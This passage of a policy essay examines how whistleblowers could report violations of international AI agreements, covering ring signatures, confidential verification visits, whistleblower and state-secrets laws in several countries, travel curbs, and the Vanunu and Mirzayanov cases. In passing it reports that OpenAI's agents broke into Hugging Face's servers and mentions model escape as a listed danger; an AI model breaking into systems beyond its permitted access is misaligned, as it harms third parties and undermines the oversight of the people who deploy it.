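The verification body runs all 200 calculations forwards and checks the total. The signer's number looks as random as everyone else's, so even someone with unlimited computing power cannot pick it out. The real scheme combines the results in a more complicated way, because a signature based on a plain sum would be easier to forge.

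The engineers need keys that the verification body trusts. Employees should register their keys directly with that body, because a lab that issued the keys could keep copies and sign false tips itself. An employee loyal to the lab could still sign a false tip, since the signature proves only who could have written the message, not whether it is true.

Ring signatures protect only the finished message, so they do not help if the employer's software records the text as the engineer types it, or if a camera shows the engineer at the keyboard. A list of 200 possible signers also gives little protection if only five of them knew the fact in the message.

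### Routine visits for staff under surveillance

If the employer controls the devices and the rooms, the alternative is to provide a room it does not control. Baker and colleagues propose that an AI agreement require labs to send relevant employees there regularly, whether or not they have anything to report. A round of visits might work like this:

1. The lab says which employees work on the relevant projects and computers, and the verification body checks the list.
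2. Each employee visits an office near the lab that the verification body has physically secured. All visits last equally long, so a whistleblower does not stand out by staying longer.
3. The employee reads the parts of the lab's declarations that cover their own work. They do so on a computer that representatives of both sides watch over, though neither can see the screen or keyboard.
4. The verification body takes a cryptographic hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the declarations. This confirms that the employee saw the same version that the lab submitted elsewhere.
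5. The employee talks to the verification body in private and can point out a mismatch or describe a violation.

Compulsory visits to the verification body keep the group of suspects large. If visits were voluntary and only three of 200 employees went, the lab would have three suspects. When everybody goes, the lab can narrow the group only by working out who knew the reported fact. The visits are confidential rather than anonymous, but they let the verification body ask questions and judge the answers.

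Half-hour visits by 200 people would take a manageable 100 hours per round. The cloud company AWS and the chipmaker TSMC each have about 100,000 employees, so visits by all of either company's staff would take 50,000 hours. Baker and colleagues would therefore mainly invite the most relevant staff and let people under less surveillance use online channels.

Calling only the whistleblower back for more questions would expose them. The verification body could wait for the next round, but a training run might be over by then. It could instead recall the whistleblower along with 20 randomly chosen employees, so that each has about a 5% chance of being the one it wants to question. This applies Chassang and Padró i Miquel's idea to follow-up interviews.

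No lab would accept visits that let foreign officials collect its trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree in advance on the questions and on what employees may disclose. Employees could give a broad description of the possible violation and enough information to investigate further, but no copies of models, data or code. If an interviewer asked for more than that, the employees could tell the lab.

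I think this last safeguard is risky, because it gives managers a legitimate reason to question employees about their visits. Employees would be safer taking such complaints to a joint panel, with a rule against managers asking what happened in the room.

### Where routine visits break down

A lab can coach its employees on what to say in interviews. Baker and colleagues think that colluding employees may struggle to lie convincingly, but nobody has tested this on people whose government ordered them to lie. More reliable lie detectors might help, though the researchers decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them. Coaching alone cannot stop an employee who wants to talk, because the lab cannot hear the interview. But a manager can claim that the room is bugged, and employees cannot check. The claim would not be absurd, since in the 1980s American officials found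 that Soviet workers had built listening devices into the structure of the new US embassy in Moscow. Interviewing employees abroad, as United Nations inspectors sought to do with Iraqi scientists, would reduce this danger.

The lab can leave people off its staff list or send impostors. Baker and colleagues suggest looking at publications and social media, testing whether visitors know what their job requires, and comparing the number of people in each role with the norm elsewhere. Genuine employees could also report that a colleague is missing or fake. These checks work less well for a secret team at another site, whose members the declared staff may never have met.

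Routine visits are therefore better suited to detecting false declarations and undeclared use of known computers than to finding hidden computers. The builders, guards and suppliers of a hidden data centre would not be on any lab's list, so they would need a reporting channel that anyone can use.

When work is compartmentalised, an engineer may do one small task without knowing what it is for. The verification body can still detect a violation by combining what different staff know and comparing it with the lab's declaration. Suppose a lab declares that a project used 10,000 chips, but three teams separately report that they each used 5,000 at the same time. The total of 15,000 reveals the discrepancy, even if nobody on those teams knows that anything is wrong. However, a careful lab would make each team's experience match its declaration, and detection would then depend on the few people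 who know the whole plan.

### Paying or moving someone who wants to stay anonymous

Whistleblowers can submit tips anonymously and identify themselves later, since a programme needs their identity only to pay them and a host state will want it only before admitting them. Under the SEC's system, a whistleblower can already stay anonymous throughout an investigation and give a name only to collect the reward.

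A verification body could do the same without a lawyer by issuing a secret code with the receipt for each tip. Years later, perhaps after leaving the country, the whistleblower could present the code to claim the reward. But a code can be lost or stolen, and an employer who found it would have proof of who sent the tip. Cryptographers have also designed ring signatures that let the real signer prove authorship later, but the signer would still have to keep a secret safe for years.

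If the verification body already knows the whistleblower's name, as it would after a private visit, it can limit the damage from a leak by keeping names and tips in separate offices. Investigators would work with a case number, and a small payments office would know whose it was.

Announcing a reward can expose a whistleblower too. If five people knew about a violation, their employer can infer from news of an award that one of them probably got the money. Publishing yearly totals for all cases would show employees that the programme pays rewards, without pointing to any one case.

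Relocation is harder to postpone, because the whistleblower may need to leave as soon as the employer becomes suspicious, long before inspectors prove anything. A host state could agree on terms in advance with a lawyer abroad who represents an unnamed client, and learn the name only when the client asks to come. The lawyer would have to vouch for the client's job and family details, and the host state would still need time to check them once it had the name.

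## What current law gives AI employees, and where it stops at the border

A whistleblower whose name comes out despite precautions has to rely on the law for protection. No legislature has written a whistleblower law for AI agreements, but several governments protect people who report AI companies for other reasons. Most of these laws cover only reports of domestic lawbreaking made to domestic officials, which excludes much of the information a verification body would want.

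### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad agreements to stay silent. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, explain that anyone who refused could lose vested equity, a stake in the company they had already earned. Those who signed could not criticise OpenAI indefinitely, even using facts already public.

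Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign the company's terms and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

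The apology did not change the law, so another company could still ask for similar promises. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* notes that courts sometimes refuse to enforce such contracts against genuine whistleblowers. But an employee cannot know in advance whether a court will do so, and the prospect of a lawsuit can keep people quiet even if the company would lose.

### The laws compared

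The table covers four laws in force and the main federal bill.

| Law | Who is covered | Reports that count | Permitted recipients | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Public and private employees | Violations of federal, state or local law | Government agencies; managers; colleagues able to investigate | Lost pay and other damages; penalty of up to $10,000 |
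| California SB 53 (2026) | Frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic risks; violations of SB 53 | State attorney general; federal authorities; managers; colleagues able to investigate | Court order to stop the retaliation; legal fees |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees; some contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Supervisors; American public bodies | Reinstatement, back pay, a penalty, and punitive damages in serious cases |
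| EU Whistleblower Directive, with Article 87 of the AI Act | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, volunteers, job applicants and others | Breaches of the AI Act and of many other EU rules | Employer; national authorities; EU bodies; in some cases the public | Set by each member state, but must include interim relief and full compensation |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Current and former employees; contractors | Violations of federal law; substantial and specific dangers; security weaknesses that could let outsiders steal AI technology | Attorney General; regulators; police; Congress; managers | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages |

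**California.** LawAI considers section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code the most important existing protection for frontier AI employees, because most of the companies are headquartered in California. It protects employees in any job who report any kind of lawbreaking. If an employer punishes an employee within 90 days of a report, the law presumes retaliation, which is a misdemeanour. However, the $10,000 penalty is trivial, equal to about one week of the median pay that Anthropic's engineers report.

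SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. It protects some reports about dangers that break no other law, but only if the danger involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and arises in one of a few listed ways, such as help with biological weapons or a model's escape from its developer's control. Writing about an earlier draft, LawAI gave the example of an employee who reports that a model provides expert guidance on attacks with conventional explosives. The draft probably would not have protected that employee, and the final list of dangers leaves the same gap.

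SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments made fewer employees eligible and weakened safeguards critics had wanted. The final version covers a safety researcher but not the electrician or security guard at a hidden data centre. The latter two would have to rely on section 1102.5 and point to a law their employer had broken.

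New York's general whistleblower law has no 50-victim threshold. Sayidali and colleagues call it the exception among the states because it protects reports of danger as well as lawbreaking, though LawAI describes a similar standard in Illinois. Employees must make a good-faith effort to tell their employer before going to a public body, unless, for example, the danger is imminent or the employer would probably destroy evidence.

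In September 2026 New York's attorney general, Letitia James, asked AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes a secure portal where they can do so anonymously. James did not name any company. She can already sue over poor data security, fraud and hacking. From 1 January 2027 she can also enforce the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to publish their safety measures and report incidents quickly. Breaking those requirements will then violate state law, so a New York employee will be able to report it safely, at least on paper.

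The EU's whistleblower directive covers the widest range of people, including many who would know about a hidden data centre, such as subcontractors and suppliers' staff. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended the directive to reports of violations of the act. The EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, has its own reporting channel, which Ganz and Koch describe as the first anywhere to specialise in AI. Under the directive, authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. Whistleblowers may go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent, but neither the directive nor the AI Office offers them a reward.

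The AI Act is also the closest existing law to the compute limits in proposed AI agreements. A developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 training operations. An employee who knows that the developer concealed such a model can therefore report a breach of EU law. The act does not cover models built exclusively for military or national security purposes.

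### The federal bill

The United States has no general federal law that protects private-sector whistleblowers, only separate laws for fields such as railways, food safety and listed companies. In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which would add one for AI. The bill went to the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee, and PolicySoup's page tracking the bill still listed it there in July 2026.

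Its supporters have since tried two other routes. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The same month, Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft of a much broader AI law, included a section against retaliation. In mid-September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) reported in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that no federal law yet specifically targeted frontier developers.

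The bill would be a clear improvement for someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. It would also make promises of silence unenforceable against protected reports, and give people at least six years to bring a retaliation claim, compared with 30 days under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to pass it but identify several weaknesses:

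- The whistleblower must show both that a danger existed and that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to it. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost any measure it took.
- The bill covers violations of federal law only. Someone who reported a breach of California's or New York's AI laws would need state protection.
- Researchers at outside organisations that test a lab's models may have no protection against that lab, because they don't work for it.
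- Back pay might not include equity. Courts have disagreed about this, and one Californian court recently held that stock options are not wages.

The last weakness could cancel out the doubling of back pay. An Anthropic engineer with the median pay of $557,000 gets roughly $240,000 to $310,000 of it in cash. Twice that is $480,000 to $620,000 for each year out of work, which is about what the engineer would have earned. The doubled back pay would not replace unvested shares from earlier years.

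Gitau and colleagues also propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue. Johnson and colleagues found that injuries fell further in states with larger penalties, which gives some support to this idea. Much of the detailed criticism of these laws comes from one advocacy group, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, and its collaborators. Their reading of the bill seems sound, but companies would no doubt object to some of their amendments, and nobody has measured what the amendments would achieve.

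### The firings of October 2026

News emerged in October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

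OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The company suspected the researchers of leaking model designs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). It was also concerned about security because police had recently arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room.

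The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak was a contact for METR, a nonprofit that was investigating how OpenAI's agents had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said he lost his job over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning readable to humans, and said he had removed sensitive details before sharing any material.

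The opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), adds that managers told Balesni he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. The article argues that OpenAI promised outside evaluators access and then fired people for talking to them.

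Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and asked the company to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

Even if the researchers' account is correct, California law might not help them much. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect reports to a government agency or a manager, and messages to METR and Redwood Research, which are private organisations, would probably not count. The researchers could have a better claim if OpenAI fired them for objecting internally, but only if their objections concerned lawbreaking or a catastrophic risk. They would also have to prove OpenAI's motive, which is usually difficult. Sayidali and colleagues describe an earlier case with the same problem. In January 2026 OpenAI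 fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

An agreement's verification body might well use private experts of this kind to examine a lab's models. Unless the law names those experts as permitted recipients, employees who answer their questions candidly could be in the same position as Korbak.

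### When a treaty violation breaks no national law

A treaty binds the states that sign it, but it usually binds companies only if those states pass laws to carry it out. US courts often won't enforce a treaty until Congress passes such a law. A lab could therefore cause its country to violate an AI agreement without itself breaking any law.

Suppose that an AI agreement limits training runs to 10^27 operations and a Californian lab secretly exceeds the limit. If Congress has made this an offence, an engineer who reports the run to federal officials is reporting a violation of federal law, so section 1102.5 applies, as would the federal bill if it passed. If the limit appears only in the treaty, section 1102.5 does not apply, and the engineer would have to argue that the run itself was dangerous. But a run slightly above the limit may not endanger anyone in particular. The argument would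 be difficult under SB 53, which requires a catastrophic risk, and might fail under the federal bill, which Bullock and Arnold expect not to protect reports about highly speculative future harms.

The gap is probably smallest for false declarations. If labs submit their declarations through their own government, knowingly lying in one will often already be a crime, as it is in the United States. Hidden computers and undeclared use of known ones are harder to fit under existing law. Merken and Scarcella found no broad American requirement for developers to disclose dangerous model behaviour, alarming capabilities or deception that has not yet caused concrete harm. Someone who reports that a lab has concealed such things may therefore not be reporting a legal violation.

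Employees of publicly traded companies have a partial way around this. A company that hides a treaty violation that could cost it billions might be misleading investors, in which case an employee could report it to the SEC and potentially receive a reward. But the employee would need to show that the hidden violation mattered to investors, and this route doesn't cover government laboratories, which have no investors.

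States could close the gap when they write the agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member state to pass criminal laws that forbid its people and companies from doing what the treaty forbids states to do. A similar clause in an AI agreement would turn most violations by private labs into domestic offences, and existing whistleblower laws would then cover them without amendment.

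### Reports to foreign and international bodies

None of the American laws above clearly protects a report to a foreign government or an international agency. New York's law lists the public bodies that count, all of them American. SB 53 names California's attorney general and federal authorities. Section 1102.5 refers more loosely to a government or law enforcement agency, but the reported violation must still be of American law.

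This problem could already affect an engineer in San Francisco who tells the EU's AI Office that an American developer has broken the AI Act. The act may well apply to the developer, because it covers foreign companies that sell their models in Europe. But section 1102.5 covers neither breaches of European law nor reports to European offices. A European court might side with the engineer, but it would have little power over a job in California. The AI Office's secure channel may therefore help the engineer more than the directive's ban on retaliation.

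Trade secrets add another risk. Since 2016, American law has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. LawAI explains that this is essentially the only way an AI employee can safely disclose one. The immunity does not cover disclosure to a foreign inspector. An employee could still tell a lawyer, but the immunity might not cover the lawyer passing the secret on to an international agency. The penalties are far heavier if the information is also a state secret.

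The EU's directive goes furthest, since it protects reports to EU institutions on the same terms as reports to national authorities. An EU office can therefore lawfully receive tips about companies in any of the 27 member states. This works because the member states have already agreed to common laws and to courts that enforce them. The directive does not extend the same protection to reports to a body outside the EU.

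Each member state of an AI agreement would need to pass a law that names the verification body as a permitted recipient of disclosures and gives employees immunity for disclosing trade secrets to it in confidence. A state could do this without creating a new whistleblower programme. Companies would reasonably ask for limits on what employees can hand over, such as the ban on copying models, data or code that Baker and colleagues suggest for routine visits.

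### Protection stops at the border, but payment does not

In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG* (2014), American courts held that the Dodd–Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not apply outside the United States. Liu, who lived in Taiwan, was a compliance officer for the Chinese healthcare business of Siemens, a German company whose shares also traded in New York. Siemens fired Liu after Liu told superiors about suspected corrupt payments to officials in China and North Korea, and Liu sued in New York under the Act.

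The appeals court dismissed the case. American courts presume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, and the appeals court found no such indication in the ban. The employee, the employer, the suspected bribes and the firing were all abroad, and the New York listing was too slight a connection for the ban to apply. Liu would have had a second problem under a 2018 Supreme Court decision, in which the Court held that the ban protects only people who have reported to the SEC. Liu did so only after losing the job.

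A month after the *Liu* ruling, the SEC awarded more than $30 million to a whistleblower who lived abroad, its largest award at the time. The SEC reasoned that *Liu* concerned retaliation and did not restrict awards. Ordering a German company to reinstate someone in China regulates conduct in another country, but paying a foreigner for information that helps an American case does not.

People abroad use the programme. In fiscal 2014, they sent about 450 of its 3,620 tips, or one in eight, from 60 countries. Four of the first 14 people to receive awards lived outside the United States. These figures are old, and the second is very small. They show that some people will report from abroad without any American protection from retaliation, but not how many stayed silent because they lacked it.

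In the decision rule, a foreign whistleblower can earn the reward *R*, but the SEC does not lower the chance of retaliation *q* or the loss *L*. A verification body would probably be in a similar position. It could pay a whistleblower anywhere its bank transfers reach, but it could not order a lab in another country to reinstate them.

The SEC's rules bar awards to anyone who learned the information while employed by a foreign government or one of its agencies or "instrumentalities", which can include companies the government controls. The rule could therefore exclude many employees of state-backed labs, the people an AI agreement would most need to pay.

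### Employees whose visa depends on their job

Many people at American AI companies hold temporary work visas that depend on their employer's sponsorship, such as the H-1B for skilled workers, the O-1 for people of extraordinary ability and the L-1 for staff transferred from abroad. Gitau and colleagues point out that if these employees are fired for reporting, they can also lose the right to stay in the United States, along with years of progress towards permanent residence.

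Retaliation law works too slowly to protect workers whose visas depend on their jobs. People who lose a visa-sponsored job generally have up to 60 days to find a new sponsor, change their status or leave. OSHA's retaliation investigations took 203 days on average in the early 2010s, so a worker who could do neither of the first two would typically have had to leave almost five months before learning the result. Leaving makes it harder to meet lawyers, attend hearings and find witnesses, and it could be dangerous for someone whose home government has an interest in the lab.

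New York treats a threat to report an employee to immigration authorities as retaliation, but an employer can hurt a visa holder without such a threat, just by ending the job. The federal bill does not mention immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose counting the withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation and letting the whistleblower stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the case continues. The government would grant this permission on a credible showing of retaliation, without waiting for the case to end.

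That timing matters more than the size of any later compensation, but it would also tempt some people to file false reports, as in Mechtenberg and colleagues' experiment. Requiring documents that show both the report and the employer's response, as Gitau and colleagues do, would deter the crudest false reports.

### What China offers people who report at home

China has no single whistleblower law comparable to the EU's directive, but its government encourages people to report companies and sometimes pays those who do. In 2019 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a system of "whistleblowers" and internal informants, with large rewards and strict protection for people who expose serious violations or major hidden risks.

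China's rewards are small by American standards. Under rules from 2021, its market regulator pays up to 5% of the fine for reports of major violations, with a maximum of 1 million yuan (about $140,000). On a fine of 100 million yuan, a whistleblower would get at most 1 million, while the SEC would pay at least 10 million if it collected the money. China's workplace-safety authorities have offered 15–30% of the fine, a share similar to the SEC's, but with a cap of 300,000 yuan.

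These schemes were designed for problems such as unsafe food, dangerous equipment and concealed accidents. China's 2023 rules on generative AI allow users to report services that break the law, but don't promise a reward. An engineer at a private Chinese lab could therefore report some violations to Chinese officials, who might welcome the information if the company had deceived them too.

In China, as in the United States, the official reporting channels are run by the engineer's own government. Under measures introduced in 2022, China's Ministry of State Security pays people who report threats to national security, with rewards of 100,000 yuan or more for the most valuable tips. A colleague who discovered that the engineer was talking to a foreign inspector might be able to claim a reward for reporting it.

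## What changes when the government stands behind the lab

When a lab violates an AI agreement and deceives its own government about it, officials may welcome a tip, and an engineer who reports the violation is in much the same position as someone reporting corporate fraud. Reporting is harder when the government ordered the violation or wants to hide it, because the government controls the police and prosecutors, and perhaps the courts.

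Under the decision rule, an employee reports when *m* + *pR* > *qL*. State involvement makes every term less favourable to reporting, or at least less certain.

The loss *L* grows most, because it can now include prison, exile and harm to relatives. The chance of retaliation *q* also rises. A company can search its own email system, but a government can also obtain phone records, airport records and street camera footage. The chance of success *p* falls if the state can delay inspectors while it moves the chips. The reward *R* loses its usual source, because a government won't fine itself and give the whistleblower a share.

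The moral value *m* could rise or fall. An engineer who believes that a secret training run endangers the world has a stronger reason to report it than an accountant has to report false invoices. But the report goes to foreigners, and the engineer, colleagues and family may consider that treason.

Suppose an engineer would count a prison sentence as a $50 million loss, and faces a 60% chance of retaliation and a 10% chance that the tip succeeds. Leaving *m* aside, the break-even reward is $300 million. If secure reporting cut the chance of retaliation to 2%, the break-even reward would fall to $10 million.

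### Laws that make the report a crime

Britain has a state-funded AI computing programme, and its laws, like those of the United States and China, make it dangerous to tell a foreign inspector about secret work.

| Country | Main laws | Maximum penalty | Who may lawfully hear a complaint about secret work |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Espionage Act of 1917 | 10 years per count for telling someone not entitled to know; life, or in rare cases death, for passing defence information to a foreign country | Inspectors general; Congress's intelligence committees |
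| China | State Secrets Law (revised 2024); Counter-Espionage Law (revised 2023); Criminal Law | Life, or death in the gravest cases, for supplying state secrets to anyone abroad | State bodies, under a constitutional right to report officials |
| Britain | Official Secrets Act 1989; National Security Act 2023 | 2 years for a damaging disclosure; life if the purpose harms Britain and the act is meant to benefit a foreign power | Superiors and officials authorised to hear it |

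**United States.** The heavier offence is giving defence information to a foreign government or a foreign citizen, with reason to believe it will harm the United States or help another country. A tip that exposed American cheating would help America's rivals, and most of a verification body's inspectors would be foreign citizens. Defendants cannot avoid conviction by arguing that the disclosure served the public. Reality Winner was sentenced to more than five years in prison for leaking a single report.

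Details of a private lab's commercial training run may not count as defence information. An engineer who reported the run could still face up to 15 years in prison under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 if prosecutors showed that the engineer had taken trade secrets to benefit a foreign government.

Since 1998, US intelligence staff and contractors have been able to lawfully take an "urgent concern" to Congress. They tell an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether the complaint is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence missed that deadline for a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, after government lawyers advised that it didn't qualify as an urgent concern, and Congress received it only after a public dispute.

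This channel would be useful if the president had hidden a violation from Congress, but would do little if the committees already knew and approved. A secret training run would usually have to be part of an intelligence activity to qualify, so a Department of Energy project might not qualify.

China's State Secrets Law lists science and technology among the fields that can contain state secrets, and it requires every citizen to guard them (NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024)). Officials must classify something before it becomes a state secret, so the law doesn't automatically cover everything a private lab does. But they would presumably classify a treaty-breaking project from the start.

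The full text, which NPC Observer (2024) compares with earlier versions, has several provisions that would affect an AI engineer in a classified post. Employers must screen candidates, who need "good political quality". People in these posts need official approval to travel abroad. After leaving, they go through a cooling-off period that limits where they can work and travel, and their duty of secrecy continues after it ends. If prosecutors need to know whether leaked information was a state secret, the secrecy authorities decide. The law also provides for punishing officials if they wrongly classify something and this has serious consequences, but an engineer could hardly count on that.

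Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* describes most of the 2024 changes as updates for new technology and newer laws. That seems fair for the revision as a whole. An engineer's problem comes mainly from older rules that the revision kept, including the requirement to get permission to travel.

The Counter-Espionage Law reaches further, since from 2023 it has covered documents and data "related to national security and interests" even if they are unclassified. It also applies to foreign organisations that are not spy agencies, and it counts buying such material as a form of espionage. A verification body that paid for a tip could therefore be committing espionage under this law, and the payment would be evidence against the engineer.

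**Britain.** The National Security Act defines a foreign power in terms of governments, their agencies and ruling parties, and doesn't mention international organisations. A British engineer who told an international agency might therefore avoid the life sentence, unless prosecutors argued that the engineer meant to help the agency's member governments. Government staff and contractors could still receive the shorter sentence under the Official Secrets Act. British whistleblower law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime. In 2002 the country's highest court ruled that David Shayler, a former intelligence officer, had no public-interest defence, partly because he could have asked for permission to speak and challenged a refusal in court.

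All three countries let staff complain only within the state, and none authorizes them to tell an international inspector about secret work. Courts and legislatures in Britain and the United States sometimes defy the government, which gives an engineer who reports at home better odds, but this advantage shrinks if the engineer tells a foreigner.

### Travel limits on AI staff

A whistleblower who leaves the country before reporting avoids most of these penalties. China has made leaving harder in 2026, at least for prominent people.

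The travel controls began informally, with companies asking leading researchers to hand over their passports, a practice that started at the AI developer DeepSeek (The Next Web, *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*). In April the government ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China, and stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving the country (Nusca (2026), *China restricts travel for top AI talent*). In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba now needed official approval to go abroad, the kind of rule China had long applied to public-sector staff and executives of state-owned companies.

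These reports rely on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify the one in May, according to The Standard's *China restricts overseas travel for top AI talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*. Nobody outside the government seems to know exactly which jobs the controls cover.

A regulation that took effect on 15 September lets China's commerce ministry and other departments bar citizens from leaving the country if they break export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger China's industrial or technological security. According to Sinocism's translation, *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), officials normally have to give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal. They can skip this if it might affect national security, so an engineer could first learn of a ban at the airport.

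The lawyers 宋 and 管 (2026) stress in *841 号令深度解读* that the regulation does not require travellers in general to get permission. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist quoted in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), warns that officials can define security offences vaguely, and that outsiders will learn how they use the power only from cases.

The latest reported change matters most to whistleblowers. On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips abroad. According to 黃's summary of that report, *怕都跑去美國？* (2026), this is not a blanket ban and may not apply to every restricted person's family. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) adds that the government plans to extend the list of people covered.

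If a whistleblower's relatives need permission to leave the country, they cannot quietly leave before the whistleblower reports a violation, and a refusal keeps them within reach of the police. Even an approved request leaves a record that investigators can compare with the date of the tip. Bloomberg also suggested that ambitious specialists may now emigrate early in their careers. If so, people with doubts about the government would tend to leave before they learned any secrets.

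The United States also restricts travel, though mainly for people with access to classified information. Since 2017 they have generally needed approval for private trips abroad. The government can also cancel the passport of someone wanted for a serious crime, as it did with Edward Snowden in 2013. No public American rule stops staff without security clearances at private AI labs from travelling, but that could change quickly if the government took over a project.

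### Mordechai Vanunu

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear research centre near Dimona for about nine years. He worked in an underground plant that extracted plutonium for weapons, and secretly took about 60 photographs there before losing his job in 1985. Security officials already had doubts about him because of his political activities, but did not stop him from bringing in a camera.

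He took his account to the *Sunday Times* in London, which spent weeks questioning him and having nuclear scientists check the story. During that time a woman working for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, persuaded him to go with her to Rome, where agents drugged him and took him to Israel by sea. The newspaper published his story on 5 October 1986, a few days after he disappeared.

Scientists who studied Vanunu's evidence concluded that Israel might have 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, far more than most outsiders had believed. Israel neither confirmed nor denied this, and the evidence did not reduce its arsenal. Israel had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so Vanunu had not exposed a treaty violation, and no inspectors could demand to visit the plant.

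A closed court convicted Vanunu of treason and espionage and sentenced him to 18 years. He served the full term, more than 11 years of it in solitary confinement. After his release in 2004, Israel barred him from leaving the country or speaking to foreigners without permission, and later jailed him again for breaking those rules.

Vanunu was already abroad when Israel caught him, so leaving the country is not enough to protect a whistleblower. He was most exposed while the newspaper was checking his story. A verification body would also need to check a tip, and during that time it would have to protect the sender better than a newspaper could.

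### Vil Mirzayanov

Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that designed the Soviet Union's chemical weapons. He ran the department responsible for hiding the work from foreign intelligence, which included checking whether chemical traces were escaping from the building. He knew from this job that the institute had developed a new family of nerve agents, later known as Novichoks, while Soviet diplomats were negotiating a ban on chemical weapons.

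Mirzayanov first wrote about the programme in a Moscow newspaper in October 1991. The article had little effect, except that the institute dismissed him. In September 1992 he and another chemist, Lev Fedorov, published a fuller account in *Moscow News*, and he also spoke to an American reporter. Police arrested him the next month for revealing state secrets. He was jailed twice, for several weeks in total, and his trial was closed to the public. Western scientists and politicians protested, and prosecutors dropped the case in March 1994. He later emigrated to the United States.

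Mirzayanov's disclosure appeared just as negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it had little effect on how states applied the treaty. Russia never declared any Novichoks. In 2017 inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile, about 40,000 tonnes. The next year, attackers used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. The treaty's members did not add Novichoks to the list of chemicals that states must specifically declare until 2019.

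Governments had reasons for their silence, since publicity could have spread the formulas or upset a treaty that was otherwise destroying a huge stockpile. In a leaked 2009 cable, the United States told its diplomats not to start conversations about Mirzayanov's memoir, which contained chemical structures. An AI whistleblower could face the same problem, because the other parties may believe the tip and still decide that preserving the agreement matters more than confronting the violator. This lowers *p* however good the evidence is.

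Russia punished Mirzayanov far less severely than Israel punished Vanunu for a comparable offence. Russia in the early 1990s had a fairly free press and a government that wanted Western support. An engineer who sends a tip cannot know what the political situation will be two years later.

### The Russian doping whistleblowers

The Russian doping scandal is the closest of the three cases to a violation of an AI agreement, because it involved international rules, an international body to apply them and a state that organised the cheating.

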